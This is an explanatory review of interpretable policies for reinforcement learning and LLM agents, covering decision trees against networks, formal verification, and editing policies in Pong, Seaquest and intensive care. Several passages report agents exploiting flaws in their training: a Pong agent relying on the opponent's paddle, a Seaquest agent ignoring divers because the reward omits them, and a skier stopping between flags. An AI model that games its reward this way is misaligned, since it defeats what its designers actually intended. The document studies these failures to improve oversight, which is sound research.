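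Rudin claims only that readable models do not necessarily perform worse than complex ones. The claim is strongest for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table with columns for age and income, where simple classifiers often do about as well as complex ones. Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's power grid from records dating back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. But reading the models exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose, and correcting these improved the predictions significantly.

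Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, go further and tell analysts they can "pretty much always" find a model that is both accurate and interpretable. That claim extends well beyond the evidence from tabular data, and they acknowledge that deep learning leads in computer vision.

### Why one of the good models may be simple

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released data on borrowers, with 23 features each, for a competition to explain black boxes. The organisers thought that no readable model could be accurate on these data. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report how often various models correctly predicted whether a borrower would default:

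| Model | Correct |
|---|---|
| Random forest (many trees that vote) | 69.7% |
| Neural network with eight layers | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees (many trees added together) | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Readable scoring model with two layers | 73.8% |

Each figure varied by about two percentage points between test sets, so most of the differences mean little. A single tree with seven leaves also reached about 72%. The models reached similar results in different ways. Scrambling one feature, an external estimate of the borrower's risk, raised the boosted trees' error measure by 18% but the scoring model's by only 1%.

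The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, use it to argue that a simple model is often good enough. Let L(f) be the average error of a model f on the training data, and let f* be the best model in some large family F. The Rashomon set contains every model that is almost as good:

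R = {f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ}

where θ is the extra error the user will tolerate. The Rashomon ratio, r, is the share of the family that belongs to this set.

Suppose the simple models were a random sample of n models from F. The chance that at least one of them is in the Rashomon set would be about

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

With 500 simple models and a ratio of 1%, that is over 99%. With a ratio of 0.01%, it is only about 5%.

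Simple models aren't a random sample, as Semenova and colleagues admit. A more realistic version of the argument assumes that every complicated model has a simple one that behaves almost identically, as a small tree can approximate a large one. If the Rashomon set, the set of good models, is large enough, it must then contain some simple ones. Nobody can check directly whether it is large enough, because that depends on how the models would perform on all possible data. But it is easy to compare different methods, and if many of them perform about equally well, as they did on the FICO data, the set is probably large.

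*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) gives one reason why simple models so often perform about as well as complicated ones. When outcomes are partly random, complicated models fit the randomness in the training data and then do badly on new data. Analysts who notice the problem switch to a simpler family of models, where a larger share of the models perform nearly as well as the best one in the family. Loan defaults are a good example of partly random outcomes, since a borrower's file can't show that they will lose their job next year.

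### From predictions to actions

The argument is weaker for agents. Semenova and colleagues assume that the examples are drawn independently from one fixed source, but an agent's actions determine which states it encounters, so a single mistake can affect the rest of an episode. The argument from noise also hardly applies in many simulators, because they contain little randomness. It applies better to sepsis, where patients with the same measurements often have different outcomes.

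Agents have another source of good alternatives, because the choice of action often makes little difference. A natural counterpart of the Rashomon set would contain every policy whose average return is within θ of the best, and only one of those policies needs to be a small tree. Andriushchenko and colleagues' tasks show that such a set can contain one, and dtControl2+ε searches the set for small trees.

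Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, define the Rashomon effect much more narrowly. They trained several networks to copy the same optimal policy and used a model checker to find networks that behaved identically. These networks still differed in which inputs influenced them most, so the Rashomon effect exists for agents. But because every policy in the experiment was a network, the results can't show that a simple policy would have done as well.

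Distillation gives up much of the advantage of having many good policies. Rudin and colleagues point out that simplifying an already chosen model generally reduces its accuracy, because the target is then a fixed, complicated function with no noise. A tree that imitates a network has this problem.

### A proof for mazes

For one kind of task, there is a proof that a tree can be optimal. Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin (2022), in *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes*, consider an agent on a grid with k rectangular obstacles, all aligned with the grid. The map is known, every move costs 1 and goes exactly where the agent intends, and the aim is to reach a goal in as few moves as possible. In d dimensions, there is always an optimal policy in the form of a decision tree whose depth is at most proportional to

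log k + 2ᵈ

The tests in this tree are oblique, so each may use a weighted sum of the coordinates.

In two dimensions the proof works roughly as follows:

1. Extend every side of every obstacle into a line across the whole map, and draw a horizontal and a vertical line through the goal. The lines divide the map into rectangles, and each rectangle is either entirely free or entirely blocked.
2. Call every crossing of two lines a corner. Inside a free rectangle, going right and then up costs the same as going up and then right. The agent can therefore shift any shortest route so that it leaves each rectangle at a corner, without adding a step.
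3. The infinite grid has now shrunk to a finite network of corners, and a standard algorithm finds the shortest distance from each corner to the goal.
4. Build a tree that first finds the agent's rectangle by repeatedly halving the list of lines, and then chooses among the rectangle's four corners.

The last choice needs only simple arithmetic. Suppose a rectangle runs from (0, 0) to (5, 4), with its bottom-left corner 10 steps from the goal and its top-right corner 7 steps away. From position (x, y), the route through the bottom-left corner takes x + y + 10 steps, and the route through the top-right corner takes (5 − x) + (4 − y) + 7. The bottom-left route is at least as short when x + y ≤ 3, so a single oblique test can choose between them. An agent at (2, 3) should head for the top-right corner, which takes 11 steps instead of 15.

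This result doesn't depend on noise. An optimal tree exists because so many routes tie for shortest that the designer can choose one with a convenient structure.

Mansour and colleagues measure complexity only by depth, the number of tests per decision. With 100 obstacles, there can be 201 lines in each direction. Finding the rectangle takes about 16 tests and choosing a corner takes up to three more, which a patient reader could follow. But the lines create about 40,000 rectangles. Even with one leaf per rectangle, the tree would fill around 1,600 pages at one node per line. A reader would learn far more from a map and the sentence "go to the corner that gives the shortest total route" than from the tree.

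The assumptions also exclude many real robots. The proof still holds if moves sometimes fail and leave the agent in place, but it doesn't cover a robot that slides sideways on a slope. The term 2ᵈ is only 4 on a two-dimensional warehouse floor but reaches 1,024 in ten dimensions. If someone moves a shelf, the designer has to build a new tree. Mansour and colleagues name Go, chess and Atari games as areas where networks play well but nobody had found an interpretable policy.

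### What trees lost to networks

Ringer and Tokic measured the cost on ten standard tasks. They recorded the actions of trained networks and fitted ordinary trees to them, with at most 1,024 leaves. These are six of their results, with average returns and the spread around each average:

| Task | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balancing a pole) | 488 ± 59 | 500 ± 0 |
| MountainCar | −102 ± 11 | −101 ± 10 |
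| Swimmer (a swimming robot) | 355 ± 2 | 355 ± 2 |
| LunarLander | 233 ± 58 | 149 ± 34 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 5,023 ± 356 | 8,898 ± 124 |
| Walker2d (a walking robot) | 1,815 ± 1,061 | 3,917 ± 401 |

The tree lost no measurable return in MountainCar or Swimmer, but it lost 44% of the return in HalfCheetah and 54% in Walker2d. Ringer and Tokic think the limit of 1,024 leaves was probably the cause.

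The small loss in CartPole could matter more than it seems. An episode lasts at most 500 steps, and the network's figures mean that it never dropped the pole. If the tree dropped the pole after 200 steps in one episode out of 25 and balanced it for all 500 steps in the others, its average would be 488 and its spread 59, as in the table. In safety-critical work, a failure in one run out of 25 would be a serious problem, even though the average is only 2.4% lower.

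In LunarLander, the tree did much better than the network it was built to copy. Ringer and Tokic suspect that the network was overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. They may be right, but the network scored only 149, well below the 200 that usually counts as solving this task. Concluding that trees land better than networks would require comparing the tree with a good network.

Most of these trees are also far too long to read. Even the MountainCar tree can have up to 340 leaves, while the linear policy for the same task uses nine numbers. So the table mainly measures the performance lost in turning a network into a tree, and making the tree readable may reduce performance further. In CartPole, however, Ringer and Tokic cut the tree to six leaves without hurting its performance.

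### How noise hides the cost

To shrink the trees, Ringer and Tokic count how often the agent visits each node and remove the least visited ones in batches. They run the smaller tree, and keep the cut only if the average return stays above a limit. If it doesn't, they split the batch in half and try each half separately, because a node that the agent rarely visits may still be crucial. For a version of the moon landing with continuous engine power, they report these results, among others:

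| Leaves | Average return | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 120 | 154.6 | 146.3 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 31 | 168.2 | 157.2 |

It looks as if the tree got worse as it shrank to 120 leaves, recovered by 32, and then lost 38 points along with a single leaf. But the returns vary so much from one landing to the next that some of this may be chance. If the spreads are standard deviations between episodes, the typical chance difference between the averages for 1,024 and 32 leaves is

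√((95.5² + 91.0²) / n)

where n is the number of episodes per tree. With 10 episodes each, this is about 42 points, so the measured difference of 30 would mean nothing. With 100 episodes it is about 13, and the difference would probably be real.

Picking the best tree from a long list is also risky. The 32-leaf tree had the highest average of the five trees with 29 to 33 leaves, but those five together averaged 187, compared with 148 for the five listed trees with 116 to 126 leaves. The difference between the groups makes the recovery somewhat more believable, though neighbouring trees share most of their branches and aren't independent evidence.

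The pruning method adds its own bias, because a tree with a few lucky landings is more likely to pass the test and be kept. Running the chosen tree again on new episodes gives a fair estimate. Running the network from the same starting positions also removes some of the noise from the comparison.

### The largest task without a gap

Ringer and Tokic's trees learned by imitation, but *Approximation-Free Differentiable Oblique Decision Trees* (Panda, Genest and Easwaran, 2026) trains trees directly on the reward. It uses a neural network whose adjustable weights are exactly the numbers in the tree's tests, so training the network also trains the tree, and nothing is lost in conversion. On tasks with up to 32 inputs and 10 separate actions, these trees matched ordinary networks and clearly beat trees trained by other gradient methods and by imitation.

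But the trees are oblique, and a single test on 32 inputs can contain 33 numbers. A tree with only seven such tests would contain 231, which is a lot to read. The result shows that using a tree need not reduce performance on these tasks, but a reader might still reject the tree.

The programs in *Scheduling That Speaks* are easier to read and solve problems that are larger in another sense. The biggest set has 100 jobs and 20 machines, which means 2,000 operations to schedule. The scores show how much longer each schedule took than the best one known:

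| Method | 15 jobs, 15 machines | 100 jobs, 20 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Best single factory rule | 17.71% | 7.74% |
| Network that chooses among five rules | 16.96% | 7.06% |
| Short program that chooses among the same rules | 9.14% | 1.02% |
| Best network that builds schedules directly | 6.50% | 1.70% |
| Conventional solver with one hour | 0.02% | 3.90% |

On the largest set, the program beat every network in the comparison and even the conventional solver. This is the largest task discussed here on which a clearly readable policy matched a network, though its size doesn't necessarily make it difficult. The best single rule was already within 8% of the best known schedule on this set, compared with 18% on the small set, where the best network beat the program.

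The program also uses only five hand-picked inputs, and the search produced a separate program for each scheduling problem. A factory that gets new jobs every morning would have to either check whether yesterday's program still worked or run the search again.

Neither result comes close to an agent that works directly from a camera. Kohler and colleagues' policies failed at Seaquest even with a list of objects as input.

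### Three causes of a gap

A readable policy may do worse than a neural network because its form is too limited to express a good policy, because the search missed a good policy that the form can express, or because the inputs are unsuitable. The cause is worth identifying, since only the first is a loss in performance due to transparency itself.

The most direct way to test the form is to calculate the best score that any policy of that form can achieve. In PotholeWorld, using a tree with only one or two tests means a loss of at least 10%, whatever algorithm produces the tree. This calculation needs a complete model of the task. Without one, designers can try a larger tree and see whether the score rises, but it may rise only because good large trees are easier to find.

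Designers can test whether the search caused a low score by keeping the form and inputs fixed and searching again with another method or from another starting point. Xiong and colleagues did this with trees of depth three, which have at most eight leaves. On the firewire problem, which has 4,093 states, an earlier method scored 0.049 after an hour, on a scale where scores on some other problems reached 1. Their own method scored −0.010 from a random start, but 0.638 when it started from a tree that the earlier method had found in five minutes. Since the form hadn't changed, the search was responsible for the low scores. If a second search doesn't help, the cause remains uncertain, because both searches may have missed the same good tree.

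Another check is to give the algorithm a problem with a known solution. Panda and colleagues generated data from a random tree, copied the tree, and reset only the two weights in the copy's first test, so the algorithm had to find just two numbers. A straight-through estimator, the kind of approximation that Marton and colleagues also use, settled on the wrong weights, while Panda and colleagues' own method moved steadily towards the right ones. The task was to predict numbers, but the same check would work for an agent whose teacher is a small tree.

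Designers can check whether the inputs are limiting a readable policy by training a network on the same inputs. If the network also does badly, the inputs probably lack information that the task requires. If it does well, the inputs contain the information, but perhaps in a form that is awkward for a tree. In MountainCar, for example, a tree has to approximate the slanted switching line v = 0.044p + 0.013 with a staircase of tests. Adding the input u = v − 0.044p lets the tree replace the staircase with one test, whether u is below 0.013. This makes the tree much shorter, but the reader has to be able to make sense of u.

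These checks are just as useful when the network scores worse than the program. In the scheduling study, the network that chose among five rules had the same inputs and actions as the program, and an ordinary network can closely approximate the program's few weighted sums and thresholds. Its poor score is therefore probably due to its training. The reward arrives only when the schedule is finished, which makes it hard for the network to learn which choices helped.

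In HalfCheetah, the network and the tree both choose actions from the robot's 17 inputs, so missing information is unlikely to explain the tree's 44% loss. One plausible cause is the tree's form. Each leaf of an ordinary tree holds one fixed action, so 1,024 leaves allow at most 1,024 combinations of forces for the robot's six motors, while even four force levels per motor would give 4,096. Another plausible cause is the search for a good tree, since Ringer and Tokic fitted the tree to imitate the network using a standard greedy algorithm. Fitting larger trees to the same network, and training a 1,024-leaf tree directly on the reward, would help to separate the effects of form and search.

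## Checking and correcting a readable policy

An owner might accept a slightly worse policy if people could read it to find and fix its faults. Researchers have reported several cases where they tried this, but in each one, testing the agent without reading its policy might have found the same fault.

### The wrong paddle in Pong

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents that receive the objects on the screen, compute relations between them, such as distance, and choose an action with a decision tree. They followed the tree's path for one moment of a game and saw that the tree compared the height of the agent's paddle with the height of the opponent's, and that the agent was largely ignoring the ball.

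This works because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball with a small delay. Delfosse and colleagues found a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle the more reliable guide.

A good player might watch the opponent in order to aim past it, so a reader could easily have dismissed the finding. The researchers therefore made the opponent invisible while it went on playing. The agent's performance dropped to about the level of random play, and so did that of ordinary deep networks whose policies nobody could read. Heatmaps for those networks had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which made it look as though the networks were using all the relevant objects.

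Delfosse and colleagues corrected the agent by removing the opponent from its inputs and retraining it. Its average score in ordinary Pong was 17.2 before the correction and 17.5 after, compared with −20.7 for random play. Nobody could have noticed the fault or the correction from those scores, but the corrected agent could also play against the invisible opponent.

A black-box test can find this fault too. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested six kinds of deep network in a version of Pong where the opponent stands still after returning the ball, which should make the game easier. Five networks' scores fell from between 5 and 20 to between −13 and −18, while the sixth, IMPALA, fell only from 9 to 6. Anyone could have run this test without reading a policy, but researchers had trained agents on Pong for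 about ten years without discovering the fault, and reading the tree gave them a reason to try it.

Researchers now know what to try, so they can find many such faults without reading the policy. Blüml and colleagues made similar changes to 15 games, most of them simplifications. People's scores rose in 13 of the games, while even IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, stopping all the cars cut one network's score from 27 to 0. Such a result shows that the agent has a fault but doesn't identify it. Agents with readable trees did better, losing less than 30% in 9 games, but they too did much worse in most games where the gameplay itself had changed. Making a policy readable doesn't remove its faults, so someone still has to look for them.

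### Turning a tree into inequalities

Reading and testing can both miss rare faults. A proof can rule them out, and decision trees make proofs fairly mechanical, because each leaf has an action and the tests leading to it define a region of states. The five-node tree for MountainCar has three leaves, where v is the car's velocity:

| Region | Action |
|---|---|
| v < 0 | push left |
| 0 ≤ v < 0.06 | push right |
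| v ≥ 0.06 | coast |

Suppose someone claims that a car rolling right at 0.002 or faster will still be rolling right one step later. To prove this, a computer searches for a counterexample, which would be a state with v ≥ 0.002 and a next velocity v′ ≤ 0. A push changes the velocity by 0.001, and gravity can reduce it by at most 0.0025, so the search has three parts:

- In the "push left" region, v is below 0. That contradicts v ≥ 0.002, so there is no counterexample here.
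- In the "push right" region, v′ is at least 0.002 + 0.001 − 0.0025 = 0.0005.
- In the "coast" region, v′ is at least 0.06 − 0.0025 = 0.0575.

No region contains a counterexample, so the claim is true in every state, including those no test has visited. If the claim started at a velocity of 0.001 instead of 0.002, it would be false, because a car at position 0 with a velocity of 0.001 would have v′ = −0.0005 and start rolling back. The computer would report this state, and an engineer could replay it.

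A claim about many steps needs one copy of these inequalities for each step. Bastani and colleagues proved such a claim for a simplified Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent and the agent loses if the ball gets past its paddle. The game can go on forever, but the proof only has to cover 40 steps. If a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always gets back there within 40 steps, the same argument applies again from that point, and the agent never loses. Their tree had 31 nodes, 16 of them leaves, which allows 16⁴⁰ sequences of leaves over 40 steps. A logic solver can still check them all because it doesn't have to try them one by one.

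The tree had played 50 test games perfectly, but the solver found a way for it to lose. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could swing back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues looked at the example and found that they could either add a test at the top of the tree that chose a safer action in those states or make the paddle slightly longer. The solver then proved that either repair alone keeps the agent from ever losing.

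More testing might have found the losing start, since a tree that plays 50 perfect games could plausibly still fail in up to about 6% of games. But no number of games could have shown that the repaired tree had no other losing starts.

Bastani and colleagues proved these properties:

| What they proved | Time | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The repaired tree never loses simplified Pong | Under 5 seconds | The ball's vertical speed must be at least 1 |
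| A pole on a moving cart stays up | 1.5 seconds | Only the first ten steps, with simplified physics |
| The pole returns to upright after a small disturbance | 3.9 seconds | Approximate physics, and a small range of starting states |
| Small changes to the inputs don't change the action in Atari Pong | Under 3 seconds per state | Only five sampled states |

The third property, stability, means that the policy brings the pole back to upright. The original network and its tree both kept the pole up for the whole of every test and earned the maximum reward, but neither was stable in this sense, so the researchers had to train a new tree with a different teacher. In Atari Pong, they couldn't prove anything about winning because they had no equations for how the game works.

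### Do the proofs apply to the network?

Bewley doubts that proofs about a tree hold for the network it imitates, because VIPER trains its trees largely on states the trees themselves reach, and the network may reach different ones.

Even training on the right states wouldn't fully solve this, because a proof covers every state in a region, and the tree and the network might disagree in even one of them. In simplified Pong, the losing start was a fault in the tree but not in the network. Bastani and colleagues say they have no way of knowing whether the network has other losing starts. The proof therefore helps an owner who lets the tree play, but it doesn't make the network safer. A proof about the tree would also apply to the network if the tree reproduced it exactly, as the trees of Topin and colleagues do.

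Researchers can also verify a network directly. In 2018, Bastani and colleagues used Reluplex, a leading tool of the time, to check a Pong network at the same five states. Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of them and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. Verifying the 769-node tree took under 3 seconds per state, and verifying a tree with 7,967 nodes took 36 to 40 seconds.

These times no longer reflect what is possible with networks. As of 2026, the best tools can check how image classifiers with millions of weights respond to small changes in a single image. Those classifiers are far larger than any of these trees. Claims about what an agent will do over many steps are harder to check, because the tools usually rely on approximations whose errors can build up from step to step.

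If the possible states can be listed, a network is not much harder to check than a tree. A program can run the network on every state, record the actions in a table, and give the table to a model checker, so the difficulty depends more on the number of states than on the kind of policy. Gross and colleagues used a model checker on networks in 2025. A tree still has the advantage that people can repair it by hand when the computer finds a counterexample, as Bastani and colleagues did by adding one test to the tree.

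### Changing one line

*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) describes INTERPRETER, a method designed to make such repairs easy. It distils a network into a small tree and prints the tree as a Python program. A test in the program can use one input or the difference between two, such as the heights of the paddle and the ball.

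One of their examples is Seaquest, in which a submarine shoots enemies and picks up divers. The manual tells players to rescue as many divers as they can, but the game rewards killing enemies and gives nothing for each diver saved. The agents therefore learned to leave the divers on board and keep fighting. The researchers added one line at the start of a 32-node program:

```
if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"
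```

The condition presumably means that a diver is on board, in which case the submarine heads for the surface. The original agent saved at least one diver in 18.6% of cases, and the edited agent in 98.5%.

Counting the rescued divers would have been enough to find this fault, so the readable program mainly helped with the repair. There is also some doubt about how good the repair was, because the measure counts only the first diver, while the goal in the manual is to rescue as many as possible. A submarine that surfaces every time it picks up one diver might not save many. The new line also puts the submarine in situations that may have been rare when the rest of the program was trained, so the whole agent needs testing again even after a one-line edit.

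The Pong program had the same weakness as Delfosse and colleagues' agent because one of its six tests used the opponent's height. Kohler and colleagues replaced `Enemy.y` with `Ball.y` without retraining. The edited program played ordinary Pong as well as before, and no longer did worse when the opponent stood still. This edit was unusually easy because the two heights are nearly always close, so the old thresholds still worked. If someone replaced position with velocity in a MountainCar tree, every threshold involved would be wrong.

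Instead of editing a policy, developers can change the reward and train the agent again, which can have surprising results. To teach an agent to ski between pairs of flags, Delfosse and colleagues rewarded it based on its distance from the flags, but it learned to stop between the first two. They then added a reward for speed, and the agent's average score rose to −6,530, compared with −23,004 without the extra rewards and −4,336 for people.

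### Nineteen decisions in intensive care

Medical treatment is harder to score than a game because doctors often disagree about what is best. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses records of 15,653 intensive care stays to study the treatment of low blood pressure. Doctors can give fluids, vasopressors, both or neither. The researchers found moments when doctors had treated similar patients differently and grouped these moments into 19 "decision regions". Their policy makes a recommendation only in those regions and follows usual practice elsewhere.

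The whole policy is therefore a table with 19 rows. The researchers learned three versions of it, with rewards based on blood pressure, the estimated risk of death and actual survival, and printed all three next to what doctors had done.

This design also makes the policy easier to evaluate from old records, because it recommends only treatments that many doctors had chosen. On a scale where the estimate for usual practice is based on 1,000 patients, the estimates for the three versions were based on the equivalent of 705 to 785. Earlier attempts with the same data had the equivalent of a few hundred patients at most.

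Some of the recommendations made sense to Zhang and colleagues. In one region, blood pressure was only slightly low and the other measurements looked normal. Doctors tended to give vasopressors there, but two of the three versions recommended no treatment. The researchers thought doctors might be overreacting to the blood pressure reading.

Other recommendations looked doubtful. In another region, the policy recommended both treatments for patients who had already received large doses of both and needed a lot of oxygen. Doctors may avoid giving these patients more fluid because it could enter their lungs. In the two regions with the lowest blood pressure, which included some of the sickest patients, two versions of the policy recommended no treatment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these patients often died whatever doctors did, so the algorithm estimated little benefit from treating them.

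Anyone who reads all 19 rows will come across this last problem. A researcher could have found it in a black box too, but only by thinking to check what it recommends for patients with extremely low blood pressure.

In response to clinicians' comments on earlier versions, the team added inputs and focused on patients whose mean blood pressure was below 65 mmHg. The survival version's estimated advantage over usual practice then grew from 0.15 to 0.37, on a scale where usual practice scored −0.67. Zhang and colleagues warn that all such estimates have major statistical limitations and don't show that a policy is safe.

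They also read the notes on 50 patients to try to find out why doctors had disagreed with the policy. The notes contained plans, such as reducing vasopressors as tolerated, but no reasons for particular treatments. Some of the doctors may have known something about the patient that isn't in the records.

Reading the policy gave the researchers questions for further study, but they didn't test any of the answers on patients. This is typical of the field. According to *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine* (2024), most such models have served to generate hypotheses, and using them at the bedside is still a long way off.

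### Why inspection fails

The simplest reason is that the policy is too long. Kohler and colleagues say that VIPER's trees often have too many rules for anyone to follow. VIPER's tree for the half-cheetah robot performs nearly as well as the network, with a reward of 4,014 compared with 4,189, but it has 9,757 nodes. A computer can check a tree of that size, but only against claims that somebody has written down, and before 2024 nobody would have thought to write "the Pong agent doesn't rely on the opponent's paddle". People can still find a fault by reading a large tree one path at a time, as Delfosse and colleagues did, but they will leave most paths unread.

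A short policy can also depend on a neural network that finds the objects in an image. The agents in both Pong studies didn't need one, because they got object positions from the game's memory, which is almost perfectly accurate. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a poor detector by hiding 5% of the objects and shifting the rest by a few pixels, and agents still learned well in every game but one. But those agents chose their actions with neural networks, so the test doesn't show how well the trees would perform with these errors.

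Systematic errors may be worse than random ones. A network that has learned to locate the flickering ball from ordinary games might use the opponent's paddle as a clue. The tree would then contain only "ball height", and the old fault of relying on the paddle would be hidden inside the detector. The intensive-care table has a similar weakness. Its 19 rows are easy to read, but a learned similarity measure and a clustering procedure assign each patient to a row, and they may group patients with quite different conditions.

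A detector can also leave out something important. Kohler and colleagues point out that if the inputs for Seaquest don't include the oxygen level, the agent can't learn to surface when oxygen runs low. Every line of its program might look reasonable, and only a reader who knows the game would notice the missing rule.

Readers also tend to find reasons for what they see in a policy. Kohler and colleagues used INTERPRETER to copy a human rule for fertilizing maize, and the resulting program matched the rule perfectly. An agricultural expert confirmed that the importance of the program's inputs agreed with agronomic principles. But the paper describes the human rule as giving fixed amounts of fertilizer 39, 45 and 80 days after planting. The program's tests use nitrogen, grain weight and biomass, and two of them subtract the number of days since planting from the amount of nitrogen. These inputs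 were probably standing in for the date, so the expert's explanation, though good agronomy, didn't describe the rule that the program had copied.

Support for a recommendation is even easier to find in intensive care, because the research is divided. Zhang and colleagues call their policy's caution plausible because recent studies suggest that doctors overuse fluids. But they also cite one study that supports earlier and more aggressive use of a vasopressor, and another that supports aggressive fluids first, so a reader could have defended nearly any row of the table. Asking doctors what they would recommend in each region before showing them the policy would be a fairer test, as would mixing in some deliberately wrong rows.

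Finally, a rule that works in the environment people had in mind can fail in the one the agent is in. Following the opponent's paddle works in Pong as long as the opponent follows the ball. The proof for simplified Pong assumes that the ball's vertical speed is at least 1. At half that speed, the ball could take up to 80 steps to come back, and the 40-step argument would no longer apply. The tree would not show this, so anyone who approves a policy because of a proof should also check the proof's assumptions about the environment, preferably against measurements from the place where the agent will work.

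## Agents built on large language models

The most capable agents of 2026 are large language models, which can read email, write software and operate other programs. They read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, the state of an agent that pays a company's invoices is all the text it has received so far, such as its instructions, a supplier's email and the results of earlier commands. A neural network assigns a probability to every possible next token, a simple procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Some of the resulting text is commands, such as "pay invoice 301", which other software carries out.

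The network is the agent's policy, and no readable policy of the kinds described so far can replace it. A decision tree needs a fixed list of inputs, which free text doesn't provide. With a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 1,000 tokens. Even a small language model with eight billion parameters has about 119,000 times as many as the MountainCar network. Leonelli concludes that the black box is now "the environment, not a modelling decision". Researchers have responded in at least four ways, each of which makes something different readable.

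### Letting the model write the policy

A language model can write a short program and then leave the decisions to it. Zhu and colleagues' racing cars worked in roughly this way, and they drove faster on new tracks than cars controlled by plain networks. For invoices, the program might be:

```
if supplier in approved and invoice.total <= order.total:
    pay(invoice)
else:
    ask_person(invoice)
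```

This program is simulatable because anyone can work through it, and decomposable because each test has a plain meaning. Nobody can follow how the language model produced it, but that matters little once a person has read the program and frozen it. The nine-number MountainCar formula also came from a process that nobody could follow.

The program stops being readable if it hands the hard part back to the model:

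```
if model("Does this invoice look genuine?") == "yes":
    pay(invoice)
```

This version is shorter, and would score better on most proxies for interpretability, but the one test that matters is a black box.

An agent may also write a new program for every task. Each program is then one long action, and the policy that chose it is still the language model. If the agent handles 50 tasks a day with 200 lines each, someone has to read 10,000 lines a day, which takes about 14 hours at five seconds a line. Reading the programs is therefore more practical for jobs that repeat, where people can read a program once and use it many times. But the most capable agents are valuable largely because they can do jobs that nobody has written a program for.

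### Building named concepts into the model

Another approach is to keep the language model but design it so that people can read part of its computation. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, which has about eight billion parameters. It learned to fill in blanks in text, and it writes in blocks of 64 tokens.

Like other language models, it turns the text at each position into a long list of numbers, h, and computes a score for each possible token from h. A higher score makes the token more likely. Steerling-8B adds a step between h and the scores, which splits h into three parts:

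h = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known concepts come from a library of more than 33,000, which Madsen and colleagues built by having other models label text. They range from broad themes such as sports to details such as a sarcastic tone. The unknown concepts, about three times as many, are unnamed patterns that the model learned by itself. The remainder is the part of h that neither the known nor the unknown concepts account for.

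Each token's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, so it splits into the same three parts. In an invented example, the token "approve" has a score of 3.7, with 1.7 from known concepts, 1.6 from unknown ones and 0.4 from the remainder. The 1.7 from known concepts might consist of 1.2 for "accounting" and 0.5 for "formal tone".

Madsen and colleagues stress that this split is exact, but it is exact by definition, because the remainder is whatever must be added to the concepts to complete the sum. If the concepts were meaningless, the split would still be exact, with a larger remainder. They warn that such a split could be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". To guard against this, they train the model to recognise the labelled concepts, and randomly drop parts of the remainder during training so that the model learns not to depend on it.

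By their measure, concepts account for an average of 87.6% of the scores after the second stage of training. That figure includes both known and unknown concepts. In the invented example, concepts account for 89% of the score, but named concepts account for only 46%. A buyer should ask for the share that comes from named concepts.

The names may also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. The model would compute the concept's contribution correctly, but a reader would misunderstand it. In a blind test, people rated how well names fitted sets of characteristic words. The library's names scored 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people. But the test doesn't show that each concept inside Steerling-8B carries only what its name suggests.

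The design supports three kinds of attribution, which is Madsen and colleagues' term for tracing an output to something:

- **Concepts.** The split shows how much each concept added to the score of each token.
- **Input.** The model compares each input token with a blank. Blanks are familiar to it from training, whereas the usual replacements, such as a row of zeros, are unlike anything an ordinary model has learned from.
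- **Training data.** A search through about 11 billion passages finds those most similar to the output. Madsen and colleagues are explicit that this shows similarity and doesn't show that the passages caused the output.

The input scores come from Integrated Gradients, a method covered by Bilodeau and colleagues' impossibility theorem. Familiar blanks solve the problem of unrealistic inputs, but they don't obviously remove the theorem's limit. Blanking out the word "urgent" in an email and running the model again is a safer way to find out whether the word led to a payment.

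At each position, the final model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts. A reader could add up these 160 contributions, so the last step of the computation is simulatable for a single token. But a reply of 500 tokens can involve 80,000 contributions, and a reader still can't see why a concept was active, because that depends on the billions of numbers that produce h. Madsen and colleagues describe inherent interpretability as a guarantee for specified questions, and don't claim that the whole model is understandable. Such a guarantee is much weaker than being able to read a policy's whole computation.

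### What the named concepts cost

Madsen and colleagues compared Steerling-8B with open models of similar size. The figures are average scores in per cent, over seven tests for the base models and six for the versions trained to follow instructions:

| Model | Base | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
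| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

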